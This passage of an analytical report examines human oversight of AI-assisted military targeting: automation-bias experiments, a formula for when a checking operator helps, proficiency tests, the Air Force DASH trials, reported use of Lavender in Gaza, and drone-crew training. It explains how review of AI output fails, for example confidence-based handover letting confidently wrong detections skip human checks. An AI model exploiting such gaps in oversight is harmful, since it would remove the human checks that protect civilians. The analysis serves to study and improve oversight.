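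On the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. These rates appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, which would lower them. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The cadets' rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4 to 12.1 percent, but that whole range is below the civilians' predicted rate.

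The cadets' results also undercut an assumption of the original survey. Horowitz and Kahn defended using the public partly because they saw no reason why people who identify aircraft for a living would do the task differently. The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did, even though they don't identify aircraft for a living either.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the cause, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The academy teaches cadets about AI and about decisions with grave consequences. But AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice after controlling for the other factors, which does not fit well with either that explanation or the curve from the larger survey. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, close to the 50 percent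 expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, although five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well the researchers said the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, whereas civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration. It probably would be in a real unit, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often, so cadets who heeded the description gained nothing. An analyst who knows that NGA has accredited a model could likewise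 trust it too readily in a place where it performs badly.

The West Point results are much less informative about under-reliance. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, but that figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. If the AI's advice was correct in half of the cadets' 516 easy rounds with advice, the 229 "rejections" would mean they rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who did so well in practice.

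Most research on more senior personnel addresses other questions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. But stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. In a study by National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals said they relied more on an AI that explained its recommendations, but they did not actually do so. They were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, regardless of the level they chose.

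*Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study in which participants got advice on ethical military decisions from either a robot or a human. No one advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." That is encouraging, but people who defer to a machine may not notice or report it, and a moral dilemma invites more reflection than the fortieth yellow box an operator sees in a shift. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 participants to do analysis with or without an AI tool. They were testing what the tool added rather than what people do when it is wrong.

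The best available evidence on how targeteers respond to wrong AI labels comes from West Point students looking at drawings of aircraft. It seems plausible that the direction of the result, but not the rate, applies to trained staff.

### Practising with software that fails

If general knowledge of AI helps so little, trainees might benefit more from seeing the software fail. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks, diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair. The operator can verify the diagnosis, but has to click on each tank or gauge to see its reading. The clicks record which readings each operator looked at, information the aircraft and drone experiments lack.

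*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes the group's first attempt to reduce over-reliance through training. In that experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper warned all trainees that the aid could fail, and had it give some of them wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only warned, but were no more watchful when the aid gave no diagnosis.

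In a follow-up, Bahner and colleagues tested the opposite kind of failure. They trained engineering students on ten faults, and for half of the students the aid missed two of them without raising an alarm. All the students then worked through 14 more faults. The aid missed two of these and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Had seen missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm showed | 14.4 | 19.1 |
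| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second | 22% | 18% |

The training worked very well for the kind of failure it included, but it did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. When the aid finally gave one, 74 percent of the students followed it, in about equal proportions from both groups.

By the second missed alarm, the warned group had experienced one real failure and was nearly as alert as the trained group. People learn quickly from a first failure, and the purpose of training is to have that failure happen somewhere harmless. The percentages are imprecise because the analysis included only 23 students, but the gap on the first missed alarm is too large to be due to chance.

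An exercise that only shows trucks being mislabelled might therefore not help people who assume nothing is wrong when Maven flags nothing, as some staff reportedly did before the Minab strike. A course would need to include both wrong labels and missed problems.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports better results on wrong diagnoses. Its 88 participants were engineering students who had trained to find faults by hand, passed a test to take part, and been warned to cross-check the aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. When it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students in that half followed it (4.5 percent), compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail (20.4 percent). Seeing 20 correct diagnoses beforehand rather than five made no clear difference.

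Of the 11 students who erred, six had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one but still followed the wrong diagnosis, and four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. An examiner who checks only whether an analyst opened the recent satellite image would miss this second kind of error.

A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The Berlin experiments, which Manzey also worked on, are more consistent with this conclusion than they may appear. Seeing failures reduced errors in one study without eliminating them, and made no difference to wrong diagnoses in another. Students still made errors even though all of them had been warned, which suggests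 that a course needs to do more than tell students that AI makes mistakes.

These experiments also do not show how long the benefit lasts. The students saw the failures and took the test in the same session, whereas an analyst might not see her first serious model error until months after training. To maintain analysts' proficiency, a unit would probably have to plant failures in their routine work.

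Besides training, one remedy is to change the system's design. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the AI's answer. However, most of their participants changed their answers when the robot disagreed, even though they had committed to them before the robot spoke. Deciding first may help people who can go back to the evidence, but it did not protect these participants, who had only a shaky memory to rely on.

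### When a checking operator makes things worse

Over-reliance gets most of the attention in this research, and it would be easy to conclude that operators should just be more suspicious. Some arithmetic shows why that can backfire. Let *a* be the probability that the software is right. Let *c* be the share of its errors that the operator catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. The probability that the final answer is right is then:

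a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Suppose software is right 90 percent of the time and its operator catches half of its errors. If she also overrules 5 percent of its correct outputs, the share of right answers is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, slightly better than the software's own 0.9. The first term covers correct outputs that she leaves alone, and the second covers errors that she catches. If she overrules 10 percent of the correct outputs, the share falls to 0.86, and the unit would get more right answers by using the software without her.

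She improves on the software only if the formula gives more than *a*:

a − af + (1 − a)c > a

(1 − a)c > af

c/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. At 90 percent accuracy that number is nine, so she has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a correct one.

| Software is right | c/f must exceed | Highest f that still helps, if she catches half the errors |
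|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 75% | 3 | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

More accurate software therefore needs a more discerning operator. An operator who raised accuracy from 90 to 90.5 percent with the old software would, behaving the same way, lower it from 95 to about 92.8 percent after an upgrade. More accurate software may also make operators less discerning. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

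The relevant accuracy also depends on where the operator works. In the earlier comparison of two places, the same accredited model labeled launchers correctly 190 times out of 192 at a military depot but only 19 times out of 39 on a fishing coast. An operator who catches half the errors and overrules 5 percent of correct labels would raise accuracy on the coast from 49 to 72 percent, but lower it at the depot from 99 to about 95 percent. Her skill is the same in both places, so no single pass mark for "checking AI" could be right for both.

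All of this treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they rarely are. If letting an error through costs *k* times as much as overruling a correct output, the condition becomes:

c/f > a/(k(1 − a))

The analyst in the first launcher example caught four of five false labels and wrongly rejected ten of 95 real launchers. Her *c* is 0.8 and her *f* about 0.105, a ratio of 7.6. With software that is right 95 percent of the time, the ratio must exceed 19 for her to improve simple accuracy, so she reduced it. Under the weighted rule, she still helped if leaving a civilian truck on the list is more than 2.5 times as bad as dropping a real launcher from it. Most people would accept that weighting for a list of targets to attack. For a Patriot crew with a missile coming at them, rejecting a correct label can be the deadlier mistake, so *k* may be less than one.

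The choice of *k* belongs more to commanders and lawyers than to psychologists. At present, operators make it themselves, probably without knowing it, each time they decide how suspicious to be.

The formula also doesn't show whether operators would do better without the software, because it compares the operator and software together only with the software alone. In Holbrook's first experiment, the robot's advice was no more accurate than a coin toss. Participants were right 72 percent of the time before hearing it and about 63 percent afterward, assuming they started out equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to agree. They were still clearly more accurate than the robot, but they would have done better without its advice. Good software can also fail to help. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested an automatic aid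 for spotting undersea threats. People used it sensibly, but when they were alert they detected and classified targets no better with it than without it.

### What a proficiency test should measure

A test of someone who checks AI output should report *c* and *f* separately, and measuring both need not take much longer than measuring *c* alone. The 290-label exercise described for Maven users contains 29 errors and 261 correct labels. An operator who wrongly rejected 13 of the correct labels would have an *f* of 5 percent, give or take about 2.6 points. That is precise enough to identify a checker who rejects far too many correct labels.

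The examiner should set the share of wrong labels close to what the operator will see at work. If half of the labels in a test are wrong, people will look for errors harder than they would on a normal shift, and both numbers will be misleading. The pass standard should depend on the model's accuracy where the operator will use it and on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. A large change in the model's accuracy would be a reason to recalculate the standard and perhaps retest operators.

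The experiments suggest further additions to the test. The operator should do part of it without AI, to show whether the software improves or worsens her work. Some items should contain a problem that triggers no alert. The examiner should record what she opened and also ask what she saw. Some testing should happen late in a shift, because participants in the undersea study grew more confident in their false alarms as they tired.

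It would be worth running such a test on a few dozen working analysts before writing any standard. Nobody can tell from the published experiments whether a typical targeteer catches 30 percent or 90 percent of a model's errors, or how many correct labels she rejects.

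## Two ways of dividing work between people and software

The number of software errors an operator catches depends partly on which part of the job is left to her. In recent US Air Force trials, crews chose among plans for dealing with a target that somebody had already identified. Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists that in Gaza, software nominated people and buildings for attack, and analysts had to notice when a nomination was wrong. A person can be good at choosing among plans but poor at spotting wrong nominations.

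### The Air Force's DASH trials

An air battle manager directs aircraft and other forces during a battle. The Air Force has mapped more than 50 decision points in this work, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. In 2025, the Air Force ran three short experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software worked on a different kind of decision in each experiment, and the crews made the final choice.

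The first sprint, in April, dealt with which actions are possible, permitted and desirable when something appears on the battlefield, such as an enemy to attack or a unit to resupply. Four companies and a team of military programmers wrote the tools. US and Canadian battle managers first fought a simulated battle with only their usual equipment, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. An assessment team compared the two rounds. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the software. Because the round without the software came first, practice may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

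In the second sprint, that summer, software matched a weapon to an identified target. Accounts of the results differ. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as human teams. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said it produced ten options to the human teams' three.

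In the third, in September, the software built whole courses of action, adding the refuelling, jamming and other support that an attack needs. The results in the last row of the table come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and most of those in the second row come from Claude.

| Sprint | Decision given to software | Crews alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Which actions are possible and permitted | Baseline | Decisions in a seventh of the time, three times as many valid solutions, errors about equal |
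| DASH 2 | Which weapon suits the target | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options, errors about equal |
| DASH 3 | A full course of action | About 19 minutes, 48 percent valid | Under a minute, 97 percent valid for the best tool |

### What the scores leave out

The gap between 48 and 97 percent may not reflect ordinary work. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the trials, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). His team deliberately put the crews under pressure, gave them an hour and set problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material beforehand, which people, unlike the computers, forgot.

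The 97 percent figure also comes from the best of several tools, and its developers had reformatted the spreadsheets and other data so that the software could read them. In a real war, somebody would have to do that with data that changed every hour. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

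The Air Force scored the plans itself. Its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance and workload in the second sprint, but in its public accounts the service doesn't explain what made a plan "valid" or how many plans the percentages cover.

The DASH 3 percentages compare plans made by software with plans made by people. For anyone setting a proficiency standard, the biggest omission is how often crews accepted the software's invalid plans. Some of the errors would have been easy to miss. Claude described a tool that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can block the weapon's view of the target. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, called some of the output "80% solutions" and a good starting point. That is a sensible attitude, but nobody has reported whether she and her colleagues could reliably find what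 those solutions got wrong or left out.

An Air Force crew could move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" simply because the software produces more options. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a person "in the loop" helps create the decision, whereas a person "on the loop" makes some final decisions after the computer has sorted and prioritised everything. In the second sprint, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An operator reading one company's output as it arrived would have had about 0.6 seconds per solution. She would have to look only at the top few, so the software's ranking would largely determine which solutions she considered.

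A follow-on experiment in May 2026 chained the three decisions together. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes a captain who said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now finish five or six in that time. That is one participant's estimate, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data was still being analyzed.

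Chaining also compounds mistakes. If each of three steps is right 90 percent of the time and errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A crew that checks after every step can stop an error early, but the checks take up some of the time saved.

### What Israeli officers say they checked

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the best-known account of the Israeli arrangement, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. A related system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

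According to these officers, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. One reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure it was a man. The officers also said the system was known to err in about 10 percent of cases. Ynetnews reports that this figure came from random sampling, after which the army approved extensive use. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it.

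But twenty seconds was one officer's habit and may not have been typical. Dwoskin (2024) reports in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Her sources said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war started. One soldier said that some units then attacked people without corroborating the prediction.

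The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, they denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Their directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own restrictions. Staff must also weigh the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. A spokesman quoted by SpaceWar said both an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target.

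The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because the IDF describe what their directives require, the officers describe what people did, and a unit can ignore a directive. They do contradict each other about whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that outsiders cannot settle the facts without access to the systems. It adds that even if the IDF's description is right, analysts would need to understand how a database linked its records and how reliable the links were.

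### What the analysts knew

Little has been reported about training. Dwoskin's soldier said some of those who attacked without corroboration were poorly trained in using the technology. Other sources told her that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had cut Arabic specialists while engineering and technical jobs grew to 60 percent of its staff, twice the share of a decade earlier. An internal audit found that some of the unit's Arabic-language software interpreted key slang incorrectly. An analyst might need good Arabic to catch such a mistake, no matter how long they studied the translation.

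Senior commanders received reports that did not distinguish software's findings from people's, so they could not know which findings needed harder questions. In its statement, the IDF says that trained pilots release its unguided bombs, but it does not mention how it trains analysts or whether it tests them.

Later accounts add more about the scores than about the people checking them. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), international law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe Lavender as giving everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Whoever runs it can set the score above which a person becomes a target. They say the model starts from a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them. Because they draw partly on the earlier journalism, their analysis is more useful for explaining the allegations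 than for confirming them.

*Israeli AI experiments in the Gaza war raise ethical concerns* (Erekat, 2025) recounts an April 2025 New York Times report that Israeli officers had used another AI-enhanced technology to look for Ibrahim al-Bayari, a Hamas commander. This task differed from Lavender's because the officers already knew whom they wanted and needed to find him. An error would therefore have concerned his location, not whether he was a militant.

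### Choosing a plan and catching a wrong target

A battle manager choosing among plans needs to know what the weapons can do, how far the aircraft can fly and what the commander wants. Much of this information is in the plan or easy to look up. For example, if a plan uses an infrared weapon, she can check the weather forecast and pick another plan if the conditions are unsuitable.

The operator has to be able to reject the entire list of ten options, which is harder than picking the best one. All ten can be bad because software that ignores cloud will make the same mistake in every infrared option it proposes. If each option had a 70 percent chance of being valid and the failures were independent, a list of ten bad ones would almost never occur. A trial could test whether operators can reject a whole list by occasionally offering only bad plans.

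An analyst checking for wrongly nominated targets gets much less help from the screen. She needs evidence that the software lacked or misread, such as what a caller meant or who carries a particular phone now. A battle manager's training would not help her determine whether a man is a militant. A DASH tool would not help either, because it takes the target as given. It could have produced a valid plan for striking the school in Minab.

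This makes the skill of detecting wrong nominations more important for civilians and probably harder to teach. But DASH assigns the question of identity to someone else, who may be approving labels in Maven all day, so it doesn't follow that the Air Force's arrangement is safe and Israel's was not.

### What fits into twenty seconds

The time available for each item limits what even skilled personnel can do. The calculation assumes an eight-hour shift of 28,800 seconds, and the last column is only a rough guess at what a person can do in each interval.

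| Time per nomination | Nominations per shift | What an analyst could do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | Check one fact, such as the person's sex |
| 3 minutes | 160 | Read a short summary of the evidence |
| 30 minutes | 16 | Open the underlying records and look for a second source |
| 5 hours | 1.6 | Rebuild the case independently |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and five of those 100 are women. An analyst who checks only that each target is male will remove five errors and leave 95. An analyst with 20 years' experience and a conscript in his first week will get the same result, because neither sees any information that would reveal the other 95 errors.

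In the earlier formula for a checking operator, *c* was the share of errors she catches. It has two parts:

c = d × s

*d* is the share of errors that the evidence she has time to examine would reveal, and *s* is the share of those errors she recognises. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, *c* cannot exceed *d*. In the 20-second check *d* is 0.05, so even a perfect analyst catches only 5 percent of errors. If half an hour with the records raised *d* to 0.8, a mediocre analyst with an *s* of 0.5 would catch 40 percent. Certification can raise *s*, but only a commander can give analysts the time needed to raise *d*.

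The published numbers don't quite support the idea that Israeli analysts had only 20 seconds per target because there were so many targets. The officer quoted by SpaceWar spoke of doing "dozens of them every day", and even 60 targets at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the shift, analysts had time to spend longer on each target.

The totals suggest the same thing. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 429 a day. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the unit that produced targets. If only 30 of them had vetted targets for eight hours a day, they could have spent 34 minutes on each target struck. Rejected nominations and sudden surges would have left less time for each. A five-hour review of every target would have needed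 268 analysts, nearly the whole unit.

Pressure from superiors may be the better explanation. Officers quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* said that before the war, several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would approve it. Once the war began, one said, superiors shouted at them to "bring us more targets". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that tools like these could be a useful start if enough analysts examined each recommendation, though the analysts would also need permission to take their time.

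Ben Daniel goes further in an opinion piece, arguing that reviewing strikes one by one reveals little about a campaign that produces targets by the thousand, even when a human signs off on each. Better training could make analysts less likely to mistake a civilian for a fighter, but it would not answer Daniel's objection if the rules let them approve a strike that killed a family along with one junior fighter.

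The Air Force faces the same choice about how to use the time saved, though far less is at stake in a simulation. If a tool cuts a 19-minute task to one minute, a crew can spend some of the other 18 checking the plan or use them all to produce more plans. Producing more plans is probably attractive, given the captain's five or six taskings an hour.

### Handing control back when the software is unsure

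If there isn't time to check everything carefully, people could check only the doubtful cases. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, who worked at the US Army War College, propose a controller that would decide case by case whether a person should check. They call this adaptive teaming.

Their controller uses two numbers from 0 to 100. One is the model's confidence in a detection. The other is the commander's tolerance for risk, set with a dial, which might be low in a crowded city and high when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. The output is one of three levels of human involvement:

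- At the maximum, a person verifies the result of every stage before the target moves on.
- At the moderate level, a person steps in only if the model's confidence or its estimate of unintended harm misses a strict threshold.
- At the minimum, software does everything up to the final authorisation, which always belongs to a person.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 as half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules apply, one for each combination, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule has a value from 0 (minimum involvement) to 1 (maximum). If the designer gives these four rules values of 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, their average is 0.5. The controller treats anything from 0.25 to 0.75 as moderate involvement, so a person would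 check this target only if it missed one of the thresholds.

The scheme works well if the model's wrong answers have low confidence. A wrong detection with high confidence is dangerous because, with a moderate risk tolerance and the same rules, it would score 0 and nobody would look at it before the final authorisation.

Confident errors arise quite naturally. The confidence number usually comes from a function called softmax, which turns the model's raw scores for each category into shares that add up to 1. Suppose a model knows only launchers, tanks and radar trucks, and it gives a refrigerated truck raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The share for "launcher" is:

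e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 ÷ 58.3 ≈ 0.94

The 94 percent means "launcher" fits much better than the other two labels. It is poor evidence that the vehicle is a launcher, because the right answer was not among the choices.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 detections, 100 of them wrong, and the controller sends the 200 least confident to an analyst who catches 90% of the errors she reviews. If 80 of the errors are in her queue, she removes 72 and 28 remain. If the enemy changes its camouflage and the model starts making errors with high confidence, perhaps only 20 of the 100 errors will be in her queue, so she removes 18 and 82 remain. Her skill and workload are the same in both cases, so nothing would warn her that more errors were being missed.

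Scores for people can go wrong in a similar way. Dwoskin's sources said that frequent changes of address raised a person's Lavender score. In a war that displaces much of the population, frequent moves are very weak evidence that someone is a militant, and the scores of displaced civilians would rise unless the developers had corrected for this. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that developers had trained an Israeli system without the targets that analysts rejected. Such a system has few examples of mistakes to learn from.

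Lowrance and colleagues accept that models make errors on unfamiliar inputs, such as winter images when they were trained on summer ones. They want analysts to spot-check raw imagery without AI cues to find targets the model missed. They also want developers to retrain the model on its mistakes, and they rely on the officer who makes the final decision.

Spot checks are the strongest of these answers because they don't depend on the model's confidence. They should cover confident detections as well as missed targets. If 5 percent of the confident labels were wrong, an analyst would have to check 59 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. At five minutes each, that would take about five hours. A unit can manage that, but it is too slow to correct a wrong label on a target already on its way to a weapon crew, and retraining takes even longer.

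The final officer is a weaker safeguard than the paper suggests. At the minimum level, the officer sees a target that no other person has examined, along with the software's recommendations, and thousands may arrive in a day. Lowrance and colleagues would spread the work among more officers to avoid a bottleneck, but that helps only if each has the time and evidence to find an error. The officer with 20 seconds was also a final check, but had too little time to find errors.

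In his Modern War Institute article, Crifasi, the retired targeting officer, instead wants doctrine to fix the points at which a person must intervene. He also objects to models whose answers cannot be explained, because commanders are legally responsible for the strikes. A fixed checkpoint still works when the model is confidently wrong, but it creates the queue that Lowrance and colleagues set out to avoid. In a large war, a tank may move or fire during an hour's wait for review.

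A command could combine the two approaches by requiring a person to examine the evidence for every individual and every building, whatever the software's confidence, and letting the controller sort tanks and launchers in open country. Lowrance and colleagues list experiments as future work, so the handover is untested. From the start, a trial should include cases where the software is confident but wrong, and should measure whether analysts who usually see only doubtful cases can still recognise an error with a confidence score of 94 percent.

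## Whether skill carries over from one role to another: the case of drone crews

Armed forces often fill new jobs with people trained for something else. They might move an imagery analyst to target vetting, or give an officer who uses one AI product an account on another, and expect the old skill to carry over. Psychologists call this transfer of skill. Hardly anyone has measured it in AI-assisted targeting, but the US Air Force has studied a similar question for more than 20 years, which is whether people need to have flown a crewed aircraft before they fly a drone.

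### Near, far and negative transfer

Near transfer occurs between similar tasks, as when someone who can fly one small quadcopter learns to fly another. Far transfer occurs between tasks with little in common, as it would if playing chess made someone better at planning a military campaign. Negative transfer occurs when old habits interfere with a new task, so that an experienced person learns more slowly or makes more mistakes than a beginner.

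In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of paper rectangles, then tested them on larger sizes and other shapes. People improved much less on the new pieces than on the ones they had practiced with. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that training in one task improves another only to the extent that the two share elements, such as the same cues, facts or actions. Training can also make performance on another task worse, which is called negative transfer. This is most likely when a familiar cue calls for a different action.

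The usual measure compares how long two groups take to reach the same standard:

percent transfer = (C − E) ÷ C × 100

C is the number of hours newcomers need, and E is the number experienced people need. If newcomers need 10 hours to learn to operate a drone and pilots need 7, transfer is 30 percent. If pilots need 12 hours, it is −20 percent.

This measure does not count the time spent gaining the earlier experience. If each of those pilots had flown for 200 hours, that flying saved three hours of drone training, or 54 seconds per flight hour. An air force that already employs the pilots may benefit from the three hours saved, but one recruiting beginners would be foolish to put them through flight school for that reason alone.

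The measure also cannot separate the effect of flight training from that of selection. Pilots have passed aptitude tests, so they might have learned to operate the drone quickly even if they had never flown. Separating the two effects would require randomly assigning recruits to flight training, but the drone studies compared people who already differed.

### Pilots and non-pilots on the Predator

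The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven drone that could carry Hellfire missiles. From a ground station, a pilot flew it with a stick and rudder while a sensor operator aimed the cameras. McCarley and Wickens's *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace* summarises a 2002 experiment in which Schreiber and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory compared seven groups in a Predator simulator. Participants practised basic manoeuvres and landings until they reached a set standard, then flew 30 reconnaissance missions. The researchers counted the attempts each person needed in training and measured how long the sensor stayed on the target during the missions.

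| Group | Attempts needed to reach the flying standard | Time on target in the missions |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced Predator pilots | Fewest | In the top group |
| Air Force pilots chosen for the Predator | Fewer than T-1 graduates | In the top group |
| Graduates of training on the T-38, a fast jet | Not clearly different from the chosen pilots or T-1 graduates | In the top group |
| Graduates of training on the T-1, a small business jet | More than the chosen pilots | Below the top group, above non-pilots |
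| Civilian students trained to fly on instruments | Fewer than T-1 graduates | Below the top group, not clearly above non-pilots |
| New private pilots | Not clearly different from the chosen pilots or T-1 graduates | Below the top group, not clearly above non-pilots |
| Officer cadets who had never flown | Most | Lowest, though not clearly below the two civilian groups |

Flying experience helped people learn to fly the drone. Civilian instrument pilots learned about as quickly as the Air Force pilots chosen for the Predator, but they then kept the sensor on the target for less time and were not clearly better at this than cadets who had never flown. All seven groups had met the same flying standard by then, so a certificate based on manoeuvres and landings would not have distinguished between them.

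Schreiber's team thought the T-38 graduates might have done well because their aircraft handled more like a Predator than the T-1 did. The T-38 graduates may also have been stronger candidates to begin with. *The Effects of Commercial Video Game Playing*, an Air Force thesis (Triplett, 2008), notes that candidates who score higher on the service's pilot-selection measure are more likely to qualify for fighters, and future fighter pilots trained on the T-38.

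The benefit of extra flying hours levelled off early. The pilots chosen for the Predator had hundreds more hours than the T-38 graduates and civilian instrument pilots but did not learn the basic tasks significantly faster. According to Triplett, as little as 150 to 200 hours of recent flying was enough for the simulator.

Aviation Today's *Input/Output* (2005) reports that experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators with no military flight training. It also cites evidence that experienced pilots may have to unlearn their reliance on balance and peripheral vision, especially when landing. A pilot in a ground station cannot feel the aircraft tilt and sees only what the camera shows, so those habits could make performance worse, an effect known as negative transfer.

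Army researchers reached a different conclusion about the Hunter, another drone of the period. Its operators rated most flying skills other than communication as unimportant to their work, and the researchers concluded that choosing trained pilots would help little. McCarley and Wickens suggest that the controls may explain the disagreement. Hunter operators set the flight path with knobs and left the rest to the autopilot, so their job had less in common with a pilot's. The Hunter evidence is weaker because it relies on operators' opinions, whereas Schreiber's team measured performance. Still, the argument for requiring pilots should weaken as software takes over more of the flying.

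### Video-game players

In 2011 McKinley and colleagues, also working for the Air Force, gave 30 volunteers tasks related to drone operation. Some were pilots, some were frequent video game players, and the rest were neither. The pilots were best at handling several demands at once, while the gamers were best at finding and tracking targets. The pilots and gamers did about equally well at a simulated landing, and both did better than the third group.

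These results fit the theory of shared elements, since many games involve searching a screen and following moving objects. But each group had about ten people, so the results are only a rough guide to how large the differences would be among real recruits. Being able to keep a cursor on a truck also doesn't show that someone can work out who is inside it.

Triplett interviewed nine people, including pilots and gamers, and concluded that frequent players were confident and consistently able to learn new skills. Interviews like these can suggest which elements two activities share, but can't measure how much skill carries over from one to the other.

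Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) tested judgement more directly in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*. A total of 60 gamers, private pilots and professional pilots each made 21 decisions, at three levels of danger, during a simulated civilian cargo flight. The gamers and professional pilots were the most confident. All three groups were more confident when they left a decision to the automation than when they intervened, which is worrying for anyone whose job is to overrule software. Smithsonian magazine's *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?* took the study as a sign that future drone pilots might come from gaming. That may be right for cargo flights, but the experiment did not test decisions about whether to attack.

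### A separate career for drone pilots

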